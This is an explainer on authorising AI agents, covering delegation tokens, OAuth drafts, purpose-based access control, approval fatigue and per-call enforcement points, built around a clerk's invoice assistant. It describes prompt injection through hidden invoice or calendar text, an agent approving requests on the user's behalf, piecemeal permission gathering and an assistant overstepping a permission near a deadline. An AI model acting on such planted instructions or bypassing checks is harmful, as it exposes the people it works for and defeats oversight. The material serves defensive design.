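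The assistant and the invoice service could also use mutual TLS, in which each authenticates the other with a certificate when they open a connection. But many companies place a gateway between the two, which ends the assistant's connection and opens a new one, so the invoice service receives the gateway's identity instead of the assistant's. A proof inside the message passes through the gateway intact, but someone could copy the message and send it again. Kasselman and colleagues therefore suggest giving each proof a short lifetime and a unique identifier that lets the service detect a repeat.

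### What the invoice service checks

The service should check the signature before relying on anything else in the token, since an attacker can write whatever they like in an unsigned one. Here is a sensible order for checking Dana's token.

| Step | Check | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The issuer is the firm's authorisation server and the signature is valid | Someone forged or altered the token, or the service has an outdated public key |
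| 2 | The audience is the invoice service | The assistant sent the wrong token, or someone is reusing a token meant for another service |
| 3 | The token has not expired | Usually that the task took longer than expected and the assistant needs a new token |
| 4 | The proof fits this request and its key matches the token | The caller has a copy of the token but not the key, or is repeating an old request |
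| 5 | The subject is an active account | Dana has left, or the firm has suspended her account |
| 6 | The actor is on the firm's register of agents | The firm never registered this agent, or has switched it off |
| 7 | The scope covers the requested action | The assistant is trying something the token does not allow, such as a payment |

The firm's response should depend on the type of failure. Expired tokens are routine, but an unexpired token that arrives with the wrong key suggests theft, and someone should investigate at once.

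After step 7, the service has identified the caller and the person it acts for, but it still has to check whether the assistant may read invoice 20417. The assistant may read it only if Dana's rights, the assistant's permission ceiling and the task grant all allow it.

Dana's token stays valid until 09:42 even if she changes teams before then. To catch such a change, the service could check with the authorisation server on every read that the token is still active, which requires an extra message. It could also subscribe to notices about suspended accounts and cancelled sessions. Kasselman and colleagues require any service that receives such a notice to stop using the affected tokens and any earlier decisions based on them.

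### What if Dana signs the delegation herself?

In all of this, Dana relies on the firm's authorisation server to state correctly that she delegated to the assistant. South and colleagues proposed a different arrangement in January 2025. To let an outside service verify the agent, the person it acts for and its permissions, their design uses three tokens:

- The **user's ID token** is the ordinary one from OpenID Connect.
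- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent and can include documentation about its abilities and limits.
- The **delegation token** authorises the agent to act. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, for example their hashes (short codes calculated from the contents).

If someone swapped in the marketing bot's agent-ID token, its hash would no longer match the one Dana signed. Her signature would also make it harder for a compromised authorisation server to forge a delegation, as long as the invoice service had a reliable way to learn her public key. But Dana needs a signing key, and the firm has to replace it when she loses her laptop. A company that already trusts its own authorisation server may not gain much from this. The signature is more useful when Dana's agent deals with an outside service that has no reason to trust her employer's records.

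South and colleagues use a made-up medical example to explain the extra information about the agent. A doctor's AI agent logs in to a patient portal that treats it as having all the doctor's abilities. One record includes a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the rest of the file and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's token had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked for a person to watch the video. The portal would still have to trust whoever wrote the description.

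South and colleagues acknowledge that with OpenID Connect, people may have to sign in separately for each service their agent uses, and the sign-in provider can track which services the agent visits. An agent could skip the full sign-in process and present its delegation token directly, but the service would then have weaker assurance that the delegation is current. They also consider credentials that the holder presents without involving a central provider, which would be better for privacy but need more work to match OpenID Connect's support for renewing and revoking tokens.

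South and colleagues leave much of the hard work on permissions for later. They want an AI model to translate a user's plain-language limits into precise access rules for the user to review, but they don't test how reliably models do this. They also list standard definitions of scope for common agent tasks as future research.

They reject the shortcut of having an AI company's agents write the user's name into the line of text that browsers and other programs send to identify themselves. Any program can write that line, so a service can't verify anything in it.

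### When another company runs the invoice system

Suppose Dana's firm rents its invoice system from a software company that has its own authorisation server, so the firm's server can't issue tokens for that system. But the software company probably already lets Dana sign in through her employer, and the identity assertion grant (ID-JAG) by Parecki and colleagues extends that arrangement to her assistant.

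1. Dana signs in to the assistant through the firm's identity provider, and the assistant receives her ID token.
2. The assistant returns the ID token to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to the software company's authorisation server.
3. The assistant presents the grant to that server, along with its own credential, and gets an access token.
4. The assistant uses the access token to call the invoice system.

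The sample grant in the draft is valid for 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and includes when and how the user signed in. The software company can refuse the grant or allow less access than requested. The arrangement appeals to the firm because it can see and control the connection. When two outside applications connect through ordinary OAuth, the firm's identity provider is not involved.

Dana never sees an approval page from the software company. An employer may well prefer this, because it can decide centrally which applications may connect, and clerks have one less request that they might approve without reading. But the proof of delegation is weaker. The grant shows that Dana signed in and that her firm lets the assistant reach the invoice system for her, which could be true even if she hadn't asked for anything.

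The gap can last a long time because the identity provider may accept a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential for getting new tokens, in place of a recent sign-in. A refresh token in the draft's examples lasts 14 days, so an assistant could keep obtaining grants in Dana's name while she is on holiday. To satisfy the rule, the firm would have to make its identity provider check for Dana's current approval before issuing each grant.

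The agent is also hard to identify. The grant must name the user and the client application, but the actor field is optional. An application may send a token that identifies the agent, but the draft doesn't specify how the identity provider should handle it. Key binding is also optional, and the provider's reply doesn't indicate whether it worked. Parecki and colleagues therefore tell the application to check the grant for the `cnf` field, which would be missing if the provider had ignored the proof of key possession.

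| | South and colleagues | Kasselman and colleagues | Parecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The user | The authorisation server | The identity provider signs the grant, and the other company's server issues the access token |
| Where the principal appears | In the ID token that the delegation refers to | `sub` | `sub` |
| Where the agent appears | In the agent-ID token that the delegation refers to | `client_id` | `client_id` for the application, with an optional `act` |
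| Reason for access | An optional summary of the goal | A "mission", with no method for turning it into permissions | No field |

None of these is a finished standard. The Kasselman draft reached version 03 on 6 July 2026. By 9 September, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted it and replaced it with the group's own draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which can still change a great deal.

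The IETF's OAuth working group published version 04 of the identity assertion grant on 21 May 2026. Parecki (2026) told the group's mailing list that this version includes feedback from several teams already building the system. The more general specification behind it is further along, and the IETF (2026) asked for final comments on it by 11 May.

The grant is also used with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting AI systems to tools and data. In early 2025, South and colleagues found that MCP handled communication and optional access controls but not wider identity management. Attesto Phoenix's *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)*, the documentation for a software library, now pairs MCP's authorisation scheme for companies with version 06 of the grant. A tool provider that uses this scheme can learn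 from the grant which employee a request is for. If version 06 is still built like version 04, the provider can't rely on the grant to identify the agent that is calling, and no field gives the reason for the request.

### An agent on Dana's own computer

Suppose Dana installs the assistant on her laptop instead of using the copy on the firm's server. She could then change the program's files, and other software running under her account may be able to read them. Any secret built into the program would also be in every downloaded copy. OAuth therefore calls such a program a public client, as opposed to a confidential client, which can keep a credential secret.

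Parecki and colleagues advise against using their grant for public clients, and recommend that the program instead open a browser page where the user can approve the access herself. If Dana approves, that is good evidence that she agreed to something. It is weaker evidence of which software she approved, because a malicious program could present itself to her under the assistant's name.

The laptop's security chip can create a key that never leaves the chip. A token tied to that key is useless on another computer, though malicious software on the laptop might still get the chip to sign requests. If the firm manages the laptop, it can also ask for evidence of the machine's condition before issuing a credential. The firm could reasonably let laptop agents read a few invoices but keep anything involving payments on its servers.

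### A job that runs at night

The assistant lists the firm's overdue invoices at 02:00 every night, when nobody is signed in. In this situation, OAuth lets a program get a token on its own behalf by presenting only its own credential. The token identifies the assistant but no user.

The rule still requires a principal, which here is the firm. The firm should record which department the job serves and who is responsible for it, since the token contains neither. Putting Dana's name in the token because she set up the schedule two years ago would be a mistake, since the job would run with her rights and the log would attribute its reads to her.

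Dana might instead ask the assistant to check the 12 Norvik invoices each night until the supplier is paid. She is the principal for that job even while she is asleep, and OAuth's designers meant access to continue while the user is away. If the token also records the time of her last sign-in, the invoice service can read on Thursday night that it was on Monday. The firm might accept a sign-in that old for reading invoices but require a new one for anything riskier. It also has to cancel the job when Dana changes teams.

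This problem is harder for companies that host agents for many customers. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, gives every hosted agent an identifier that the platform never reuses, since a new agent could otherwise inherit permissions granted to an old one. Each agent presents a grant signed by an issuer set up for that customer's part of the platform. The invoice service decides once whether to trust the issuer, and the signature then links each request to the right customer even when no individual is involved.

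### One assistant for several people

Dana and her colleague Omar both use the assistant in their team's chat. Dana's token can name only one subject, so a request from Omar needs another token with his name in it. The scaffolding has to choose the right token for each request. If it uses Dana's token to answer Omar's question, he could learn about invoices that only she may read, which would make the assistant a confused deputy.

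Separate tokens alone don't keep Dana's information from Omar. After the assistant reads an invoice for Dana, the contents become part of the text its model works from. If Omar's conversation shares that text, the assistant can repeat the details to him without requesting the invoice again, so the invoice service can't prevent it. The firm also has to keep the conversations and any stored memory separate. South and colleagues suggest something similar for an assistant that someone uses both at work and at home, with separate credentials for each so that information from work documents doesn't end up in personal forms.

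If the team wants one shared report on Norvik, the firm could make the team the principal and give it only the access that every member has. If a payment needs approval from two clerks, the firm could put a joint identity in the token, but it would have to keep its own record of which two people approved.

### What the token shows about the model

Dana's token and its accompanying proof show that the request came from the holder of a particular key, which the firm's systems issued to software they recognised as the assistant. In the Kasselman draft, the language model is a separate component that receives text from the assistant and sends text back. The model may well run on another company's computers.

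If that company replaces the model, the assistant's program, key and SPIFFE identifier stay the same, so its requests still pass every check the invoice service makes. The firm could also rewrite the assistant's standing instructions without changing its identity, unless the provisioning component measures those instructions as part of the software.

A firm that runs the model itself could also measure the model's file. It would then know which model it had loaded, but not how that model would react to hidden text in an invoice.

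The Kasselman draft allows an agent's credential to carry extra details about the software. The firm could record the model's version there and require a new credential whenever the version changes. If the model belongs to another company, the firm would have to rely on that company to report which version is running.

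## How can an agent prove why it wants access?

The delegation token from 09:12 names Dana and the assistant, but its scope, `invoices.read`, fits almost any reason for opening an invoice. In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST asks how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and how it could log that intent verifiably. Both questions are hard to answer until someone defines "intent", because people use "why" to mean at least three different things.

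### The request, the stated reason and the aim

Suppose an auditor wants to know why the assistant read invoice 20417. One answer is Dana's request to find out why 12 Norvik invoices were unpaid. Another is the stated reason, the text the assistant produces when it makes the call, such as "checking whether this invoice is on hold". But the auditor may want to know the aim, the result that the reading serves. The aim could be to give Dana an explanation or, if hidden text in an invoice has misled the assistant, to compile a list of bank details for a stranger.

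| Meaning of "why" | In Dana's case | What a signature can do |
|---|---|---|
| The request | "Explain why 12 Norvik invoices are unpaid and draft a reply" | Establish it. A signed record shows that Dana approved these words at 09:12 |
| The stated reason | "Checking whether this invoice is on hold" | Record it. The signature shows that the assistant produced this text, which may be wrong |
| The aim | A useful reply to Norvik, or something else | Nothing. Nobody holds a key that could vouch for it |

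The stated reason is still worth keeping. A misled assistant may well write "collecting bank details as the invoice instructs", which would show an investigator that the invoice misled it. But the firm should not grant access based on the stated reason. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on logs that the receiving system writes, out of the agent's reach.

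A longer explanation does not prove the assistant's reason either. A ten-step plan written before it starts is still a stated reason, only more detailed. A tamper-proof log would protect the plan's wording without making the plan true.

W in the rule's sentence therefore stands for the request. The aim matters more to Dana, but the firm can judge it only from what the assistant does. Privacy researchers have been working on that problem for about twenty years.

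### Purpose as a label on data

Bertino, Li and Byun point out in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection* that ordinary access control concerns which users may do what to which objects, while privacy policies concern which data an organisation may use for which purposes. A phone company might promise to use customer details only for billing and fixing faults. To enforce that promise, its database needs to take purpose into account.

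*Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) describes a system that decides whether to allow access partly by comparing the intended purposes attached to the data with the purpose of each access. The system infers the purpose of an access from the user's role and from facts about the user and the system. In a later journal article, *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, Byun and Li allowed one piece of data to have several purposes and explicit prohibitions.

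Dana's firm could label its invoices for "paying suppliers" and "audit", and prohibit their use for "marketing". That would stop the marketing bot from collecting suppliers' email addresses from the invoices. But every invoice would have the same labels, so the check would pass for any of the 40,000 that Dana can read. Inferring the purpose from her role doesn't help either, because she is an accounts clerk all day and the Norvik question is one of perhaps 20 things she does.

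European law works at about the same level of detail. Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. The wording closely follows a 1995 directive that Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) quote in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*. An invoice falls under the regulation if it contains personal data, such as the name of Norvik's bookkeeper. The firm's purpose would probably be paying suppliers and keeping accounts, and reading all 40,000 invoices could be compatible with that. The paper also gives an even looser American example, a Bank of America policy that let employees see customer information "for business purposes only", which excludes almost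 nothing an employee does at work.

A 2013 thesis, *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies*, criticizes most earlier work for treating purposes as "opaque labels" with little or no meaning. A computer can check that two labels match, but it can't tell from the label "paying suppliers" whether opening a particular invoice helps pay a supplier.

*Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, by Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, proposed giving the purpose label some meaning by tying it to a workflow, a fixed set of tasks in a known order. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) treats the purpose as achieved when the workflow ends successfully. The system checks whether this user may take this action on this data for the purpose, and whether the purpose can still be achieved. For example, if a payment needs a second clerk's approval and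 no second clerk is available, the first clerk has no reason to see the payee's bank details.

This suits the job that lists overdue invoices at 02:00, because that job takes the same steps every night. Answering Dana's question follows no fixed workflow, because the assistant decides what to look up after reading the first few invoices.

### Purpose as part of a plan

Tschantz and colleagues found that earlier enforcement methods assumed somebody had already labelled each action with its purpose. They asked what would make such a label correct, and proposed that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. They published a conference version of this work, *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, in 2012.

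Their main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The physician takes a patient's X-ray and sends the medical record to the practice, which might help the diagnosis and will certainly earn the physician money. An auditor has to decide whether the transfer was for treatment. The transfer was not for treatment if the physician sent the record before taking the X-ray, because the practice can do nothing without the image. It was also not for treatment if the X-ray had already made the diagnosis obvious, since the physician could have reached the same result without it.

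Tschantz and colleagues count an action as being for a purpose only if it is not redundant. An action is redundant if the same sequence of actions would achieve the goal without it. This test is weaker than requiring the action to be necessary, which would be too strict. A physician who must consult one of two equally good specialists doesn't need either one in particular, but whichever consultation takes place is for treatment.

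To automate this, the auditor builds a model called a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward that measures how well an action serves the purpose. A plan specifies an action *a* for every state *q*, and its value is

**V(q) = r(q, a) + γ × (expected value of V in the next state)**

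where *r* is the reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The auditor assumes that someone acting only for this purpose follows a plan with the highest possible value.

Suppose the draft for Dana's task earns one point for each of the 12 invoices it explains correctly. The assistant writes one draft and can explain an invoice only after reading it. γ is 0.99, so each step of delay lowers the draft's value by 1%. Reading the 12 invoices and then writing the draft is worth 12 × 0.99¹² = 10.64. If the assistant also reads a Norvik invoice that the firm paid last year, it earns no more points and finishes the draft a step later, so the value falls to 12 × 0.99¹³ = 10.53. No best plan includes the extra read, so an auditor who finds it in the log can conclude that it was not for Dana's purpose.

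If the assistant reads the old invoice after finishing the draft, the value stays at 10.64. Under an ordinary Markov decision process, both plans would be equally good. The rule against redundant actions is meant for such cases and excludes the late read.

Under this method, an action that achieves nothing can also count as being for a purpose. If the assistant opens an invoice that turns out to contain no explanation, reading it was still for Dana's task as long as it had some chance of helping and was part of the best plan.

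### Why one access seldom reveals its purpose

The auditor can observe only actions, and the same action can be part of several plans. Here are three possible aims for the assistant, assuming every Norvik invoice shows the same bank details.

| What the log shows | Explain the 12 unpaid invoices | Collect Norvik's bank details | Add up all spending with Norvik |
|---|---|---|---|
| One read, of invoice 20417 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
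| Reads of all 12, then one draft | Fits | 11 reads and the draft are redundant | The paid invoices are missing |
| Reads of 300 paid Norvik invoices | Does not fit | 299 reads are redundant | Fits |

A single read of invoice 20417 fits all three aims. The longer sequences are more informative, mainly because they rule some aims out. According to Tschantz and colleagues, an auditor can never be sure of the purpose behind an action, but can establish a violation if the action could not have served any permitted purpose.

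The auditor's conclusion also depends on the type of rule. Some rules allow data to be used only for listed purposes, and an action that fits none of those purposes breaks the rule. Other rules forbid one purpose. Yahoo, for example, promised not to use the content of emails for marketing, so proof that an action could not have been for marketing shows that the company complied.

Real people and programs can also pursue two aims at once. A misled assistant could read the 12 invoices, write Dana a good draft and keep the bank details for somebody else. Every read would fit the approved purpose. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not handle mixed purposes well. Their 2013 paper, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, shifts from actions to the use of information, with a type of model that represents what the planner knows. That is closer to the problem here, because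 the harm comes from what the assistant does with the bank details after a legitimate read.

The assumption of good planning is a weak point with AI agents. An assistant may carelessly open an irrelevant invoice, and the model would count this as a violation. It would also flag an assistant that reads a second record to double-check its answer, unless the model's designer gave points for certainty. Someone has to choose those points for every type of task, which is a lot of work when the task is as small as answering a question about 12 invoices.

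Tschantz and colleagues designed their method mainly for audits after the event, when the whole log is available. But the invoice service has to allow or refuse each read as it arrives, so the firm has to turn the approved purpose into a list of permissions before the assistant starts.

### A structured request for Dana's task

OAuth has a standard format for such a list. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023) define it in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396. A scope such as `invoices.read` is enough for "read this person's profile". It can't express "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A", so the standard adds a field called `authorization_details`, which holds one or more structured objects. For Dana's task it might contain these:

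```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://firm.example/invoice-access",
    "locations": ["https://invoices.firm.example"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "invoices": ["20417", "20418", "20431", "20455",
                 "20460", "20502", "20519", "20533",
                 "20534", "20571", "20588", "20602"],
    "task": "T-4821",
    "expires": "2026-02-02T09:42:00Z"
  },
  {
    "type": "https://firm.example/mail-draft",
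    "locations": ["https://mail.firm.example"],
    "actions": ["create_draft"],
    "recipient": "accounts@norvik.example",
    "max_drafts": 1,
    "task": "T-4821",
    "expires": "2026-02-02T09:42:00Z"
  }
]
```

Only `type` is compulsory. It identifies the kind of permission and determines which other fields may appear. Lodderstedt and colleagues also define five optional fields that any service can use: `locations`, `actions`, `datatypes`, `identifier` (for one specific resource) and `privileges`. None of them holds a purpose. The firm has to define `invoices`, `recipient`, `max_drafts`, `task` and `expires` itself, and `task` is the number of the purpose statement Dana approved. A task that involved a payment would need an object with the amount and the payee as well. (Signed payment mandates for shopping agents record similar limits.)

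The request contains two objects because a single object would cover every combination of its actions and locations. Separate objects also let the authorisation server put only the invoice permissions in the invoice service's token and only the draft permission in the mail system's token.

The assistant can't list the invoice numbers before it has access to the invoices, but the standard lets a server fill in details missing from a request. In one of its examples, a program asks to read a medical record without knowing the record's number, the user selects the record while approving the request, and the server adds the number. The assistant could likewise send an empty `invoices` list. The firm's server would look up Norvik's unpaid invoices, let Dana remove any she doesn't want to include, and fill in the numbers. The task number and the expiry time would also come from the server rather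 than the assistant.

The server must refuse a request with an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value. If a misled assistant adds `"approve_payment": true` to the first object, the server refuses the whole request. Lodderstedt and colleagues also warn that someone could change a request that passes through the user's browser. A client that needs to prevent this must sign the request or send it directly to the server beforehand.

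The firm can keep the text of the purpose statement in its own records. "Prepare the case for dropping Norvik" is a legitimate task, but the company that hosts the invoice system doesn't need to read it. A task number lets the firm's auditors find the statement without showing it to anyone else.

### What gets lost between Dana's words and the list

South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks and limiting the resources it can access. Computers can enforce resource limits reliably because files and invoices are separate things with names. Tasks are harder to define, so South and colleagues want the AI model that drafts the user's access rules to write them as limits on resources.

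In their example, a user lets an agent read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. The model lists the project's resources and denies access to "financials2023". That may be correct when the policy is written. But the user meant to exclude all financial folders, and if the policy works by denying named folders, the agent could open a folder called "financials2024" as soon as someone created it.

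Dana's sentence has similar gaps:

| Dana's words | What the translation might do |
|---|---|
| "Norvik" | Include Norvik Services, a separate supplier with a similar name |
| "unpaid" | Leave out an invoice that the firm has paid in part |
| "why" | Allow only the invoices, when the reason is in a purchase order |
| "a reply" | Allow a draft but not the email from Norvik that it should answer |
| "drafted" | Allow the assistant to send the email, because the mail system has one permission for writing and sending |

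If the translation leaves out a permission, it usually causes an error that Dana notices and can work around. For example, if the assistant can't open Norvik's email, she can paste it in. An extra permission is more dangerous because the task will still go well, so nobody will have a reason to look at it. When a word is ambiguous, the firm should choose the reading that grants less access.

Other parts of the request can't be expressed as permissions at all. Dana wants a reply that explains 12 late payments, and the closest permission is to create one draft. That permission covers any text, including an apology that admits the firm owes interest. Dana has to catch such an admission when she reads the draft, which is a good reason not to give the assistant permission to send it.

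South and colleagues mention existing systems that turn ordinary language into database restrictions, and researchers have tested some automatically generated policies for agents. Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone are trying a similar approach, using AI models to translate contracts into rules for access to their networks. According to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, a Vodafone manager said an agent can finish in a day what usually takes an engineer several weeks. The companies first run each new policy without enforcing it. A person must then approve high-risk changes to identities, and the companies roll the policy out gradually. They also deliberately feed the system conflicting or incomplete information to find where it fails.

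Dana's firm could borrow the idea of a trial run and have two models translate her sentence before asking her to approve anything. It would then compare the lists of invoices they produce. If one list has 12 invoices and the other has 14, the firm should show Dana the invoices that appear on only one list. Matching lists would be weaker evidence than they seem, because both models could misread "unpaid" in the same way.

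### What Dana has to see

An approval proves only that Dana agreed to what was in front of her. If the assistant writes the summary, it could show her "read 12 invoices" and submit a request for 40,000. The firm's authorisation server should therefore produce the text from the structured request itself, in words a clerk would use:

```
The invoice assistant asks to:

  - read 12 unpaid invoices from Norvik Ltd   (show list)
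  - create 1 draft email to accounts@norvik.example

It cannot send the email, change invoices or pay anyone.
Access ends at 09:42.

  Approve      Change      Refuse
```

The line about what the assistant cannot do helps because people may otherwise assume that "invoices" covers payments. The "Change" option lets Dana remove an invoice without starting again. If the request combines detailed permissions with old-style scopes, Lodderstedt and colleagues require the server to show the user both. Otherwise Dana could approve 12 invoices without seeing that an `invoices.read` scope in the same request gives the assistant access to the rest.

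In an essay for Biometric Update that traces Emily's request for a dashboard, Vuppala says the record should contain what Emily saw and approve only that. A different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation. The system accepts each approval only once, so lost messages need some care. If the mail system creates Dana's draft but its reply never arrives, the assistant will try again. The mail system should recognise the repeated request and return the first draft, so that the failure doesn't use up Dana's approval or leave her with two drafts.

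An assistant that controls Dana's browser could click "Approve" itself, and the server would still record her consent at 09:12. For riskier requests, Vuppala would accept a passkey tap as proof that a person approved. Dominic Forrest, the chief technology officer of iProov, disagrees. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, he argues that nobody can tell from a passkey alone whether the human or the agent authorised something, and he proposes a live check of the person's face.

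iProov makes face verification software, so Forrest has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But he is right about some passkeys. If the key is in a password manager that the assistant can operate, the assistant can use it. If it's on a separate device that works only when someone touches it, software on Dana's laptop can't. The firm can require the second type for payments without photographing its clerks. Neither a touch nor a face shows that Dana read the list.

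### When people approve everything

Asking about every call would produce very poor evidence. Dana's task has 13 permissions, so the firm could ask her 13 questions. At 20 such tasks a day, she would get 260 questions, which would take about 22 minutes to answer at five seconds each. Forrest mentions people who have more than a hundred agents. If a hundred agents each asked one question an hour, their owner would have to answer one every 36 seconds.

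An agent that asks for approval too often can wear down its user, even with no attacker involved, until the user approves requests without checking them. NIST compares this to a known attack on logins. Many companies confirm a login by sending a notification to the employee's phone, and attackers who have a stolen password trigger one notification after another until the employee taps "approve" to make them stop. In the log, approvals given this way look the same as careful ones.

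Some requests should never reach Dana, because someone who has answered 200 harmless questions is less likely to notice a harmful one. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation, which allows requests for more information during a task. It is useful for questions such as "which Norvik?", but NIST warns that it could also be used to ask people for their passwords. The protocol advises against using it for sensitive information.

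NIST gives no figures for how often people approve requests without reading them, and an approval rate alone would not show this. If Dana approves 98 of 100 requests, she may be careless, or the assistant may be making sensible requests. The firm could find out by occasionally adding a request unrelated to the task, such as one for payroll records while she is asking about Norvik, and measuring how often people approve these. The server would have to discard those approvals.

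It is also difficult to decide which actions a system should ask about. South and colleagues note that a system that misjudges this will either ask too often or let a critical operation through. They suggest asking only about resources that a policy neither allows nor forbids. In its October 2026 design tenets, summarised by Biometric Update in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST calls for human involvement when the stakes rise. For Dana, that could mean approving the whole Norvik task once and any payment separately.

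### Plans approved in advance

NIST's post mentions "flight plans", sets of actions that a person approves before the agent starts, as one way of reducing the number of questions. Dana's might have three steps:

1. Read the 12 Norvik invoices.
2. If an invoice is on hold because it doesn't match its purchase order, read that purchase order.
3. Create one draft to Norvik.

She approves this once, so with 20 tasks a day she answers 20 questions instead of 260. She can also judge the reads together. She can learn very little from a question about invoice 20533 alone, but she would quickly notice that a plan with 300 invoices looked wrong.

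The enforcement point, not the assistant, should check the condition in step 2. If the assistant decides whether an invoice matches its purchase order, it can open any of the 12 orders by claiming a mismatch. The invoice system already records why each invoice is on hold, so the enforcement point can read that record itself and open only the orders that meet the condition.

The plan causes problems when the task changes. Suppose the assistant finds that three of the invoices are on hold because Norvik owes the firm a credit note, and credit notes are not in the plan. If the assistant gets only an "access denied" message, it has to guess why, and a persistent agent may look for another way to get access. A draft by Yaron Zehavi of Raiffeisen Bank International would be more helpful, but services don't support it yet.

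In *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), Zehavi proposes a standard way for a service to report that a request lacks some authorisation details and what the client can do about it. The assistant could then ask the firm's server for exactly the three credit notes.

A misled assistant could use the same messages to collect permissions one at a time through correctly formed requests. The server should therefore show Dana the change next to her original task: "To explain the 12 unpaid Norvik invoices, the assistant also asks to read 3 credit notes." A request to read payroll records would look odd next to that task. The server also needs its own rules to decide whether a request goes beyond the plan. Lodderstedt and colleagues found no general way to compare two sets of permissions, because "write" includes "read" in some systems and not in others.

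If a quarter of Dana's tasks need one such change, she answers 25 questions a day, still far fewer than 260. The delay may bother her more. If she is in a meeting until 11:00, the assistant's access will end at 09:42 with three invoices unexplained. The firm could add credit notes to every plan of this kind, but then the assistant would usually have access it doesn't need. For a question about late payments, it would be better to let the assistant finish the draft for the other nine invoices and mark these three for Dana to handle when she gets back.

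## What is checked at each tool call, and how well does it work?

Dana's approval at 09:12 produced a list of 13 permissions, 12 to read invoices and one to create a draft. The list works only if the enforcement point checks the assistant's calls against it. How well that check works depends on where the enforcement point runs and what information it can get about each call.

### Why the model cannot make the decision

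A language model receives Dana's request, its standing instructions and the text of the invoices together. Surapani and colleagues attribute prompt injection to this mixing, because the model treats all the text as equally authoritative. Developers can train a model to rank a user's words above a document's, which makes it follow planted instructions less often, but the defense still depends on the model under attack. A failure rate of a few percent may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a poor summary, but it is too high for payments because an attacker can keep trying.

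The enforcement point can be an ordinary program that looks up "20417" in a list of 12 numbers. It doesn't interpret the text of an invoice, so hidden text there can't alter the check. It also stops an assistant that oversteps when no attacker is involved, like the one that tried to change a dashboard permission because a deadline was near.

One check at 09:12 would not be enough, because the assistant chooses its second call after reading the result of the first. Facts also change during the task, and by 09:30 the assistant may, for example, have used the one draft it is allowed. Checking every call applies the security principle of complete mediation to tools.

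### From proposed call to log

Suppose the assistant wants to read invoice 20417.

1. The model writes the tool's name and the invoice number as text.
2. The scaffolding turns this into a structured request and attaches Dana's delegation token and the task number, T-4821. The model handles neither.
3. The enforcement point holds the request while it verifies the token. It also puts the arguments into a standard form, so that "020417" and "20417" count as the same invoice.
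4. A policy decision component compares the request with Dana's rights, the assistant's ceiling and the task grant. It returns "allow", "refuse" or "ask Dana".
5. If the answer is "allow", the enforcement point forwards the request to the invoice service.
6. The result comes back through the enforcement point, which can remove fields the task doesn't need before the model receives the rest.
7. The enforcement point records the decision in a log that the assistant can't change.

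Steps 3 and 4 can run in separate programs, so that several enforcement points share one set of rules. If the decision component doesn't respond, the enforcement point should refuse the call. Otherwise an attacker could get calls through by overloading the decision component.

The tool must open the same object that the decision component checked. A file name, for example, can point to one file during the check and another a moment later. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ZTAC that finds the actual object before deciding, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same one.

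With the task number added, the log has the reference to a reason that it lacked before:

`09:14:07  user=dana  actor=invoice-assistant  task=T-4821  action=read  invoice=20417  result=allowed`

Refused calls need entries too. Three refusals in a row for bank details may be the first sign that an invoice contains hidden instructions.

### Agent, gateway or tool?

The firm can put the enforcement point in the assistant's own software, in a gateway that all its agents share, or in the invoice service. An enforcement point close to the model has more information about the task, but one close to the data is harder to bypass.

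| Location | What it can check | Bypass it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | The task, earlier results and the origin of each argument | A plug-in or script calls the tool directly |
| A shared gateway | The token, the requested object and the firm's rules for all agents | The agent uses a built-in tool or a network route that avoids the gateway |
| The tool | The exact record and its current state | The agent finds a copy of the data in another tool |

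Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system that checks tool calls against rules for the current task, shows the difference between the first two. It is available as a library that developers build into an agent and as a proxy that sits between a finished agent and its tools. A user can add the proxy without changing the agent's code, but the proxy can't control tools inside the agent that don't go through it, such as a built-in file reader. The library can cover those tools, but it requires adding a few lines of code.

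A check in the invoice service applies to every request to that service, whatever route the request took. But the check often receives only the credential holder's name, which doesn't identify the task a call belongs to. According to Surapani and colleagues, Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud platform for running agents, has this weakness. It evaluates each call against the permissions of a service role, but the evaluation doesn't include the person the agent works for.

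Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an assistant to summarise a week of meetings, and one calendar invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. If a guard in the agent's software tracks where text came from, it can refuse to send the email because the instruction came from the invitation. A gateway at the mail service receives a valid token and an outside address. If it has no information about the task, it must either block all outside email or let this message through. However, the guard never receives calls that another component makes directly to the mail service.

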